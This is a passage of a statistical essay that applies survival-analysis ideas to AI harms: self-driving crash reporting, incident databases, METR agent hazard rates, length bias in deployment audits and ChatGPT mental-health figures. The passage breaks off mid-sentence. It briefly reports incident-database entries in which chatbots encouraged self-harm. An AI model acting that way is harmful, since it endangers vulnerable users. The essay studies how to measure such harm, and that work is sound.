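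In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced broader requirements in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and some of them will be phased in. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, companies in commercial service must send the state their federal crash reports and, every quarter, the number of miles each vehicle drove autonomously (for privately owned cars, a total is enough). A robotaxi that never crashes will therefore still appear in the record, and the first quarter a new one appears gives its approximate launch date. For cars already in service when reporting begins, an analyst needs another source for the start date.

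The federal record began in June 2021, years after carmakers had started selling driver assistance. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers both automated driving systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also report tow-aways within five days and many lesser crashes monthly.

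Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The data include the model year, which gives a car's rough age but not the age of its software, which may have been updated a week earlier. Earlier versions of the order required a monthly report even from companies with nothing to report. The 2025 version dropped that requirement, so an analyst can no longer use an empty report to confirm that a company was still under observation.

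| Record | Began | Launch dates | Use | Units without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, test cars | 2014 | No | Test miles | Included in the miles |
| California, commercial cars | 2026 | Approximate, for new cars | Quarterly miles per vehicle | Yes |
| Federal order | 2021 | Model year only | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | 2020 | No | No | No |
| OECD monitor | 2023 | No | No | No |

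### Thirty seconds before a crash

The federal order applies if automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch it on also counts, even if the car rejected it. Without this window, the order would not cover a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact.

The rule defines exposure by looking back from the crash, but we can restate it looking forward, so that a car is exposed at any moment if someone used or tried to use automation in the previous 30 seconds. The rule therefore avoids the mistake of grouping units by something that happened later. Using mileage "with automation engaged" as the denominator causes a problem, though, because it leaves out the 30 seconds after each switch-off, while crashes in those seconds count.

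Suppose a driver-assistance feature has no effect on crashes, and a driver uses it for 20 minutes of every hour. If the driver uses it in two ten-minute stretches, the 30-second window after each stretch adds one minute in total. Crashes from 21 minutes of driving are then attributed to 20 minutes of feature use, and crashes from the other 39 minutes are attributed to 40 minutes of manual driving. The rate ratio is (21/20) ÷ (39/40), or 1.08. If the driver uses it in 20 one-minute stretches, the windows add ten minutes. The ratio is then (30/20) ÷ (30/40), or 2, so the feature seems to double the crash rate. The real distortion could be larger, since drivers often take over when the road is getting dangerous.

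An analyst can remove this error by counting the 30 seconds after each switch-off as exposed time, but this requires the cars' logs. The error is negligible for a robotaxi that drives itself all day.

### What the incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, opened to the public in 2020 and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. Both gather news reports of harm, so neither tracks any particular system from that system's launch. Editors can add older cases, and the AI Incident Database includes self-driving incidents from as early as 2014. But they can add an old incident only if a journalist wrote about it and someone later found the article.

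Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that these sources favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm, which is a serious weakness for anyone studying delayed harm. A single entry can also cover many cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024, each covering one case, and 12 entries for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

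### Six phases and two records that disagree

Abraham and colleagues tested whether such a database can at least show how a type of harm is developing. Their scheme has six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A rule assigns each month to a phase based on how far that month's count is from the average and whether counts have been rising.

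They applied the rule separately to self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and to collisions reported to the California DMV. The comparison covers 85 months by their count, though the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The rule assigned the same phase in both records to 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

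Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase. California's data are never in that phase, because test cars had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two records matched 13 times, which is still poor because about eight matches would be expected by chance.

The records also differ in scope. The California reports concern test cars in one state, while the 75 incidents from the database's full period, 2014 to 2025, come from several places and include allegations about how Tesla described its driver assistance and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the DMV record fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose as press coverage surged.

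According to Abraham and colleagues, experts reading the database can find shifts that the statistics miss. Acting as the experts themselves, they set aside incidents involving Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and focused on California. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as a competitor in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the October 2023 accident, in which a car dragged a pedestrian. The last two dates fall within about six months of two of the five breaks that an algorithm had found in the DMV's collision counts.

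This is weak support for expert panels, because the readers had also analyzed the DMV data and so were not blinded. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and they acknowledge that they identified changes in the amount of driving, not in the risk per mile.

### Why late entry can't be corrected here

Correcting for delayed entry requires a risk set at each age, but an incident database contains only harm events. An analyst would also need launch dates to work out how old each system was when it caused harm, and data on the harm-free systems to calculate a rate.

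Adding launch dates to an incident database would not be enough to estimate the risk of harm. Suppose a database lists four incidents, in systems aged 2, 5, 9 and 14 months. If the analyst treats those four systems as the whole risk set, the estimated chance of remaining free of harm falls to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0 at those ages. The estimates would be the same no matter how many systems without a listed incident existed.

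### Harms that have not surfaced yet

Late entry tends to hide harms that come soon after launch. Incident databases also have the opposite problem, *right truncation*, which hides harms that take longer to appear, because a system enters the database only if its harm has happened by the time someone reads the database.

Suppose half of all harms surface one year after launch and half after three years. Systems launched at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 will eventually cause 100, 200 and 400 harms, respectively. An analyst reads the database just after the start of 2027.

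| Launched at the start of | Eventual harms | Quick harms in the database | Slow harms in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2025 | 200 | 100 | 0 (100 due in 2028) |
| 2026 | 400 | 200 | 0 (200 due in 2029) |
| Total | 700 | 350 | 50 |

Only one harm in eight appears to be slow, when the true share is half, and the average delay looks like 1.25 years instead of 2. Growth makes the distortion worse. Without it, if each year's systems were going to cause 100 harms, the database would contain 150 quick harms and 50 slow ones, so one in four would appear slow. The analyst might also conclude that newer systems fail sooner, since every recorded harm from the 2025 and 2026 launches came one year after launch.

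The correction compares delays only among systems that launched early enough for all of those delays to be observed. Here only the 2024 systems have been out for three years, and their harms split evenly, 50 to 50. When there are many delays, the analyst starts with the longest and works down, at each step using only systems launched early enough for a harm with that delay to have surfaced.

Unlike the correction for late entry, this method needs no data on harm-free systems, so incident databases could support it by also recording each system's launch date. Abraham and colleagues suggest adding details such as model size and training data to incident reports, but a launch date would be more useful for this method. Even then, the method would give only the timing of harms that surface within three years of launch. It couldn't show how many systems cause harm, or whether other harms take five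 years to surface.

News reports of the self-driving incidents also lagged behind the events, by a mean of 170 days, although the researchers' fitted curve implies a median of only about 17. They adjusted the counts for the latest six months upward to allow for late reports. This adjustment accounts for harms that have happened but are not yet in the news, but not for harms that have yet to happen. The federal crash data have a similar lag, because the reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash. NHTSA warns that makers of Level 2 systems may learn of a crash late or never, and that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

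### Proposals for a denominator

The federal order collects no mileage, so *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) is too generous in describing self-driving cars as the one field where missing denominators are largely not a problem. Abraham and colleagues had to divide incidents from several places by miles from California tests to calculate their rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles.

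In other fields it isn't obvious what to count. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting model outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. Outputs are the most complete measure, but one hospital stay can generate hundreds that nobody looks at. Encounters are the easiest to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. Decisions seem the best compromise, though most electronic health records don't yet flag them.

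Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. The analyst uses direct measurements where they exist, combines partial sources where they don't, and otherwise relies on expert judgment. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer. Partial sources can be very indirect. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the GitHub stars of eight software projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months.

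Comparing trends cancels out a constant reporting bias, but when harm is delayed, even perfect totals can mislead. Suppose 1,000 systems launch every January, each runs for four years, and 10 percent cause harm in their fourth year. Each year 4,000 systems are running and 100 cause harm, or 2.5 percent. Then launches double to 2,000 a year. The share falls to 2.0 percent, then 1.7, then 1.4, because the additional systems are still too young to cause harm, even though no system is safer than before. Mengesha and colleagues would classify this as "mitigating", their category for growing exposure with falling harm per unit of exposure. In the fourth year the share returns to 2.5 percent.

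An analyst needs exposure broken down by age to avoid this error. California's quarterly miles for each vehicle come closest. The AV Safety Data Act, which Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in January, would have NHTSA collect mileage nationally. Under the House text from the U.S. Congress, the data would include monthly miles by make, model and model year, which would at least separate older cars from newer ones.

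A rival bill, the U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would be less useful for this purpose. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, companies would report their total automated miles every quarter for at least five years, and a national repository of serious crashes would replace the federal order. In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) objected that it required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. The bill could therefore supply the missing mileage data needed to calculate crash rates but record fewer of the crashes.

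## Why failure rates seem to fall during long agent tasks

AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. In 2026 some researchers concluded that an agent's hazard of failure nevertheless declines as it works through a task, so an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started. Here the unit is one attempt at a task, time zero is the start of the attempt, and the event is failure rather than harm.

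The data come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe its current collection of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's "human time". For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. METR runs each AI agent on the tasks, usually several times per task, and fits a log-logistic curve to the results:

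S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a human t minutes. The agent's 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is about 4 minutes for GPT-4. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, with a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would take to do the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

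A constant hazard also implies that an agent's 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than their half-lives would suggest.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard because of a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale and the *shape* k determines whether the hazard rises (k > 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k < 1). The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

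If an agent's risk of failure really fell during a long task, it would be better not to restart one that had worked well for hours, because restarting would bring back the high early risk.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a curve of success rate against task length can't show how the hazard changes during a task. Each METR task has only one length, so the curve compares an agent's success on some tasks with its success on other, longer ones. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the curve can suggest a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within every task.

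Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour of human time, and the other half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1.0.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour since the previous length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.29 |
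| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0% | 22% | 0.11 |

The apparent hazard falls by three-quarters because nearly all the long tasks the agent succeeds at are easy ones. Ord warned in a footnote to the 2025 paper that averaging tasks with different hazards could have this effect.

In the usual model of such frailty effects, each unit's hazard is a shared baseline hazard multiplied by a number Z of its own. Here Z is the task's difficulty for the agent, and the probability of completing task i is

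pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ (t/s)^k)

The shape k now describes a single task. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β could come from any k of at least β, given a suitable mix of task difficulties. Likewise, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 could come from any k of at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

Dividing the 80 percent horizon by the 50 percent horizon gives a quick check of whether a log-logistic curve allows a constant hazard. The ratio is 4^(−1/β), which is at most 0.25 exactly when β is at most 1. METR's reported ratios of 0.17 to 0.25 meet this condition.

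Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, to show that the problem can be as large as the reported effect. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape parameter of 0.532, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of one task help because its difficulty stays the same. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 82 percent of easy one-hour tasks and 14 percent of hard ones, or 48 percent overall. That equals its success rate in single runs of two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run.

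If instead all tasks were equally hard and the agent's hazard really fell as in the last column of the table, both runs of a one-hour task would succeed about 40 percent of the time (0.64 × 0.64). A single run's success rate doesn't drop that low until tasks are about 2.85 hours long.

The general result follows from squaring the probability of one success:

pᵢ² = exp(−2Zᵢ (t/s)^k) = exp(−Zᵢ (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

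Two successes at length t are therefore as likely as one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. If we plot length on a log₂ scale, where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. The shift is 1 if the hazard is constant, larger if it falls, and smaller if it rises.

This works only if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and the runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is accounted for. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence. That suggests tasks differ widely in difficulty, although runs that failed together for some other reason would also raise the figure.

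### Are the first steps equally hard?

To treat k as a description of what happens during a run, we also have to assume that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. We can rarely test it with data on whether agents finished their tasks. As long as success falls with length, one survival curve can usually fit the results, even if the early steps of the long tasks were unusually hard.

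Zhao therefore built a task in which a program could check every step. A language model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the latest number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. A 24-step task is the same as the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so under the prefix assumption, the model should succeed equally often on those steps in both tasks.

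Each of four experiments used 100 new problems and ran each problem eight times at each task length. Zhao wrote down the designs in advance but did not file them with an outside registry. The table shows the drop in the share of runs that got all the common steps right when those steps were part of a longer task.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Drop in percentage points (95 percent interval) |
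|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption failed every time. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

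Longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. In the third experiment, Qwen3-8B lost 11.5 points when the lists were doubled but the prompt still asked for only 24 answers. It lost another 1.3 when asked for all 48, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The total loss was smaller, at 9.5 points, probably because of an instruction added to some of the prompts. For gpt-oss-20b the two losses were 16.9 and 11.4 points. The models also wrote more when the lists were longer, so the extra errors could come from looking up entries in a longer list or from a longer chain of reasoning.

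Zhao also looked at the hazard within single runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. If a problem's hazard were constant or falling, its chance of 48 correct steps would be at least the square of its chance of 24. In the pilot, the chance of 48 correct steps was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square. The hazard therefore rose during the run for at least some problems.

These results come from arithmetic puzzles and two fairly small models, so they don't show that METR's tasks violate the prefix assumption. Those tasks plausibly could, though, because a programming task that takes a person eight hours probably comes with more files and longer instructions than a ten-minute one, and the agent has to deal with them from the start.

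### METR's runs again

Zhao applied the two-run method to two releases of METR's public data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. In the main analyses, no model's 95 percent interval for the shift 1/k lay entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. Many intervals were wide, though, so a falling hazard remains possible.

For the strongest models (50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes), many estimates pointed to a rising hazard. GPT-5's shift in the older release was 0.27 (0.12 to 0.48), which corresponds to a k of about 3.7.

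Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a server failure, which would make their outcomes agree too often and the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore also made the comparison using only runs from different batches. The intervals still lay entirely below 1 for all five of the strongest models in the older release, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer one.

The finding also depends on how METR measured human time. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely below 1 when all tasks in the newer release were included, but none did when only tasks that engineers had completed while being timed were included.

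Even the favorable results depend on a log-logistic curve, an unchanging mix of difficulties and the prefix assumption. If METR's tasks break the prefix assumption in the same direction as the puzzles, final outcomes will overstate k. In the replication with more random output, Zhao's two-run estimate of k was 5.2 using only final outcomes at different lengths and 3.6 using checkpoints within the longer runs.

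The evidence for a declining hazard is therefore weak, but METR's data don't establish a rising one either. Researchers would learn more about how the hazard changes by recording whether each run is still correct at a few fixed checkpoints, on tasks that share their first steps, than by fitting another curve.

### Old deployments that rarely fail

Old deployments may also have a low hazard either because their owners have fixed faults in them or because the fragile ones have gone, as in the fleet whose error-prone deployments had nearly all disappeared by month 6. Replacing an old deployment with a new copy raises the risk if age itself makes deployments safer, but if the fragile ones have simply gone, the copy should be about as safe as the survivor it replaces.

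Knowing when each deployment first caused harm isn't enough to tell whether individual deployments grow safer, because a mixture of different constant hazards can produce the same falling curve. Copies would help in the same way as repeated runs. Suppose an owner launches many different agents, each as two identical copies doing similar work. If hazards are constant but differ between agents, both copies will be free of harm at month 3 as often as a single copy is at month 6. If deployments grow safer, both copies will be free of harm at month 3 less often than a single copy is at month 6. This test doesn't need the prefix assumption, because a deployment observed at month 6 has also been observed at month 3.

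The copies must share whatever makes an agent fragile. If one copy gets more difficult customers, the pair will survive together less often, and the owner may wrongly conclude that deployments improve with age. Copies with the same design can still face different risks. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* notes that even genetically identical laboratory animals kept in controlled conditions age differently.

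Another test is to look at harm that doesn't end a deployment. If every deployment stays under observation after causing harm, the fragile ones remain in the average, so a falling incident rate means that deployments are causing less harm. The cause could still be a change that affects all deployments, such as a better underlying model, rather than their age.

If some deployments do leave, an analyst can still learn something about how fragile they were from their earlier incidents. *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* describes a "shared frailty" model for patients with repeated side effects, which gives each patient one hidden risk level for all their events. An analyst could use the same kind of model for deployments with repeated incidents.

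Frailty also distorts comparisons between groups. According to *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, leaving out important differences between units can make a constant effect appear to change over time. Suppose half of all deployments have a hazard of 0.20 a month and half 0.02, and a tool given to some of them at launch doubles the hazard of each deployment that has it. The hazard ratio is 2 at launch. By month 6, more of the high-hazard deployments have failed in the group with the tool, and the average hazards among the survivors are 0.077 with the tool and 0.066 without it, a ratio of 1.18. An analyst who started observing then would estimate that the tool raises the hazard by only 18%, although it still doubles the hazard of every deployment that has it.

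### Do experienced users improve, or do others leave?

The same problem arises when the units in usage logs are people. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic explains that people stop approving every action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. But it pools everyone who signed up after September 19, 2025, and does not report following the same users from early sessions to later ones. As with the rise in automatic approval, some of the increase could come from users quitting.

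A separate study of Claude users by Anthropic (2026), part of its Economic Index, covers a single week in February 2026, so it didn't follow the same people over time. Conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, with Claude judging success. The gap was about 3 points within the same kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjustment for factors such as model and country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by using Claude, but acknowledges an "inherent survivorship bias", since the data leave out people who signed up long ago and then quit. Adjusting for the task doesn't correct this bias.

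Users leaving could by itself produce a gap this large. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and half in 60 percent, and nobody improves. If 90 percent of the more successful users and 40 percent of the others are still active six months later, the average success rate rises from 70 to 74 percent. Comparing the remaining users with their own first conversations would show no change.

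## Dementia patients, running deployments and weekly counts of chatbot users

To measure how long people live with dementia, researchers could follow healthy people until some fall ill and die, but that takes many years. They have more often recruited people who already had dementia, and their estimates of median survival after the first symptoms ranged from 5 to 9.3 years. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival after the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues, 2001) argued that these estimates were too high because of length bias, since people who died soon after onset were less likely to be recruited.

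The data came from the Canadian Study of Health and Aging, which screened a random sample of 10,263 people aged 65 or older in 1991 and 1992. Clinicians found dementia in 1,132 of them. The survival analysis covered the 821 who had Alzheimer's disease or vascular dementia and a known date of onset, which was usually when they first saw a doctor about memory problems. By the second round of the study, which began in 1996, all but 180 had died.

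Median survival from onset was 6.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 6.2 to 7.1) without correction and 3.3 years (2.7 to 4.0) after correction for length bias.

Later studies support the direction of the correction. *Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?* compared new and existing cases in one population. The two-year hazard ratio for death was about three times as high in the new cases, even though their dementia was milder.

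The size of the correction is less certain. NEJM Clinician describes a study that followed 13,004 older people in England and Wales and so observed dementia from its start. Among the 438 who developed it, median survival was 4.5 years, well below 6.6 years but above the whole confidence interval for the corrected Canadian figure. A meta-analysis of 261 studies, also summarized by NEJM Clinician, found a median of 4.8 years after diagnosis, which often comes after onset.

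Differences in age could explain part of the gap, since corrected median survival in Canada ranged from 5.7 years for people who fell ill at 65 to 74 to 2.8 years for those who fell ill at 85 or older. The Canadian researchers also left out 134 otherwise eligible people because they had no date of onset. Mild dementia was twice as common among them, so the 3.3 years may be somewhat too low.

### The length-bias formula

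Suppose new cases begin at a steady rate of λ a month, and their durations have density f(t) and mean μ. On the day of a survey, the cases of duration t that are still going are the ones that began in the previous t months, so their number is λ × t × f(t). Adding up all durations gives λμ cases in total. The durations in the survey therefore have density

g(t) = λ t f(t) / (λμ) = t f(t) / μ

and their mean is

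∫ t g(t) dt = E[T²] / E[T] = μ + σ²/μ

where σ² is the variance of the durations among all new cases. If every case lasts equally long, the variance is zero and there is no bias. If cases end at a constant hazard, σ equals μ, and the survey's mean is exactly twice the true one.

The same formula applies to distances. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats an AI model as reliable at scattered points and prone to error in the gaps between them, like a bridge that sags between its supports. If half the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge walks 80 percent of the distance on long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is (4 + 64)/(2 + 8) = 6.8 meters. In this model, users encounter the AI's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest.

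### A snapshot of running deployments

Suppose owners launch 100 AI deployments a month, half of which last 1 month and half 11 months. Suppose also that harm does not stop a deployment. On any given day, 50 short deployments and 550 long ones are running. An auditor who lists them all and follows each to its end will find a mean duration of 10.2 months, although the mean across all launches is 6 months.

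| | All launches | Running on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Share that last 11 months | 50% | 92% |
| Mean duration | 6 months | 10.2 months |
| Hazard 0.02 a month for all: share that ever cause harm | 11% | 18% |
| Hazard 0.20 for short, 0.01 for long: average hazard | 0.105 | 0.026 |
| Same unequal hazards: share that ever cause harm | 14% | 11% |

When every deployment has a hazard of 0.02 a month, the snapshot makes harm look more common than it is. A short deployment has a 2 percent chance of causing harm before it ends, and a long one has a 20 percent chance. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 11 percent, but long deployments make up eleven-twelfths of the auditor's list, which raises the average to 18 percent. The hazard is 0.02 in both columns, so an auditor who reported harm per month of operation would have made no error.

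The bias reverses when short deployments are much more dangerous than long ones, for instance because owners soon end pilots they built in a hurry. If the hazard is 0.20 for short deployments and 0.01 for long ones, the average hazard is 0.105 across launches but 0.026 in the snapshot, about a quarter as high.

Both hazards are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. If each deployment can cause harm repeatedly at its own constant rate, the 600 running deployments will cause 50 × 0.20 + 550 × 0.01 = 15.5 harm events next month, or 0.026 per deployment. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs that figure, while an owner about to launch a deployment of unknown type needs 0.105.

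### When launches are growing

All of this assumes steady launches. Suppose they instead grow at a rate r, so that launches a months ago ran at e^(−ra) times today's rate. The number of running deployments with duration t is then proportional to f(t) multiplied by

(1 − e^(−rt)) / r

instead of by t. Growth weakens length bias, because many of the long deployments that a steady history would have left running were never launched. If launches double every six months, the long deployments make up 87 percent of the snapshot, and the mean duration is 9.7 months instead of 10.2.

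The standard correction underestimates mean duration when launches are growing. It weights each deployment by 1/t, where t is its duration. In the steady example, this turns 50 short and 550 long deployments into weighted counts of 50 each. If launches double every six months, the same weights give a mean duration of 4.7 months, below the true mean of 6. If launches double every three months, the estimate is 3.9 months.

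Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson say in *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (2008) that the assumption of a steady rate of new cases holds roughly for schizophrenia, some cancers and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, but may fail for infectious diseases. Checks on the Canadian data suggested that the assumption was reasonable for dementia. AI launches seem closer to an epidemic, since many of the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index launched recently.

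An auditor can test the assumption of steady launches by following the listed deployments until they end. If launches are steady, the survey day is equally likely to fall at any point in a deployment's life, so the average time elapsed should equal the average time remaining. If launches doubled every six months, the deployments that last 11 months would be 4.4 months old on average and have 6.6 months left.

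Launch dates alone are not enough for this test. In the steady example, 100 of the running deployments are in their first month, and 50 are in each later month up to the eleventh. The drop from 100 to 50 occurs because half of all deployments end after a month. But an inventory would also contain fewer old systems than new ones if owners never retired any and launched more each month.

### Recovering the launches

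Weighting by 1/t requires knowing each deployment's full duration. In practice some will still be running when the study ends, and a likelihood can use those too. Suppose a deployment was a months old on the survey day and ran for b months more. With steady launches, it contributes

f(a + b) / μ

to the likelihood. If it was still running after those b months, it contributes S(a + b)/μ, where S(t) is the probability of lasting longer than t. The division by μ removes the length bias, because any assumed set of durations with a high mean makes each individual observation less probable.

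In the example, let p be the unknown share of launches that last 11 months, so that μ = 1 + 10p. After the auditor has followed all 600 deployments to their ends, the likelihood is proportional to

p⁵⁵⁰ (1 − p)⁵⁰ / (1 + 10p)⁶⁰⁰

which is largest at p = 0.5, the correct share. Without the denominator, the best estimate would be 550/600, or 0.92.

The delayed-entry likelihood used for pregnancies divides by S(a) instead of μ and doesn't require steady launches. Wolfson and colleagues used a correction of this kind, so their 3.3 years doesn't depend on a constant rate of new dementia cases. However, delayed-entry estimates are less precise. In the example, only the 100 deployments that were less than a month old on the survey day can be used to estimate the chance of lasting beyond the first month. Fifty of them end at one month, which gives the correct estimate of one half, but the 500 older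 deployments add no information about it. Asgharian and Wolfson (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of the unconditional NPMLE of the length-biased survivor function*, show that the method assuming steady onset makes full use of the data when that assumption holds. For AI deployments, I would accept wider intervals in return for an estimate that remains valid when the launch rate grows.

Asgharian and Wolfson also warn against drawing an ordinary Kaplan-Meier curve of the full durations. A patient recruited ten years after onset can neither die nor leave the study before year ten, so the times of death and censoring are correlated, whereas the Kaplan-Meier method assumes they are unrelated.

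A length-biased sample contains few short durations, and no correction can restore the ones that the survey missed. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, used the Canadian dementia data to calculate how much larger a length-biased sample has to be than an unbiased one. A researcher needs 69 people in a length-biased sample, compared with 22 in an unbiased one, to be 95 percent sure that at least 80 percent of the population's survival times fall between the shortest and longest in the sample.

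### New cases and existing cases

The survey total of λμ cases leads to a formula that epidemiologists use widely:

prevalence = incidence × mean duration

*Prevalence* is the share of people who have a condition at a given time, and *incidence* is the rate at which new cases arise. Addona and colleagues used the formula to estimate the incidence of dementia without waiting for healthy people to fall ill. Prevalence among older Canadians was 6.6 percent, and mean survival after correction for length bias was 4.75 years. Dividing prevalence by mean survival gives 13.9 new cases per 1,000 people per year (12.5 to 15.3). With the same prevalence, twice the mean survival would have given half that rate.

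The Canadian study also looked for new cases directly by re-examining people who did not have dementia in the first round, and found a rate of about 10.5 per 1,000. That figure is too low because some people developed dementia and died between the two examinations, and the cases that progressed fastest were the most likely to be missed.

Prevalence can also understate differences in incidence between groups. New cases were about 26 times as frequent among people aged 85 or older as among those aged 65 to 74. But mean survival was 3.5 years in the older group and 8 years in the younger one, so, relative to the size of each age group, cases that began at 85 or later were only about 11 times as prevalent as those that began between 65 and 74.

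### What a weekly share of ChatGPT users measures

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental health are prevalences. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. With 800 million weekly users, the first two percentages come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million but did not update the percentages.

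These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some users would have had psychosis or suicidal thoughts anyway. They also don't show how often episodes begin. An episode that lasts d weeks falls at least partly within a given week if it started during that week or in the d weeks before it. If new episodes begin at a steady rate, then

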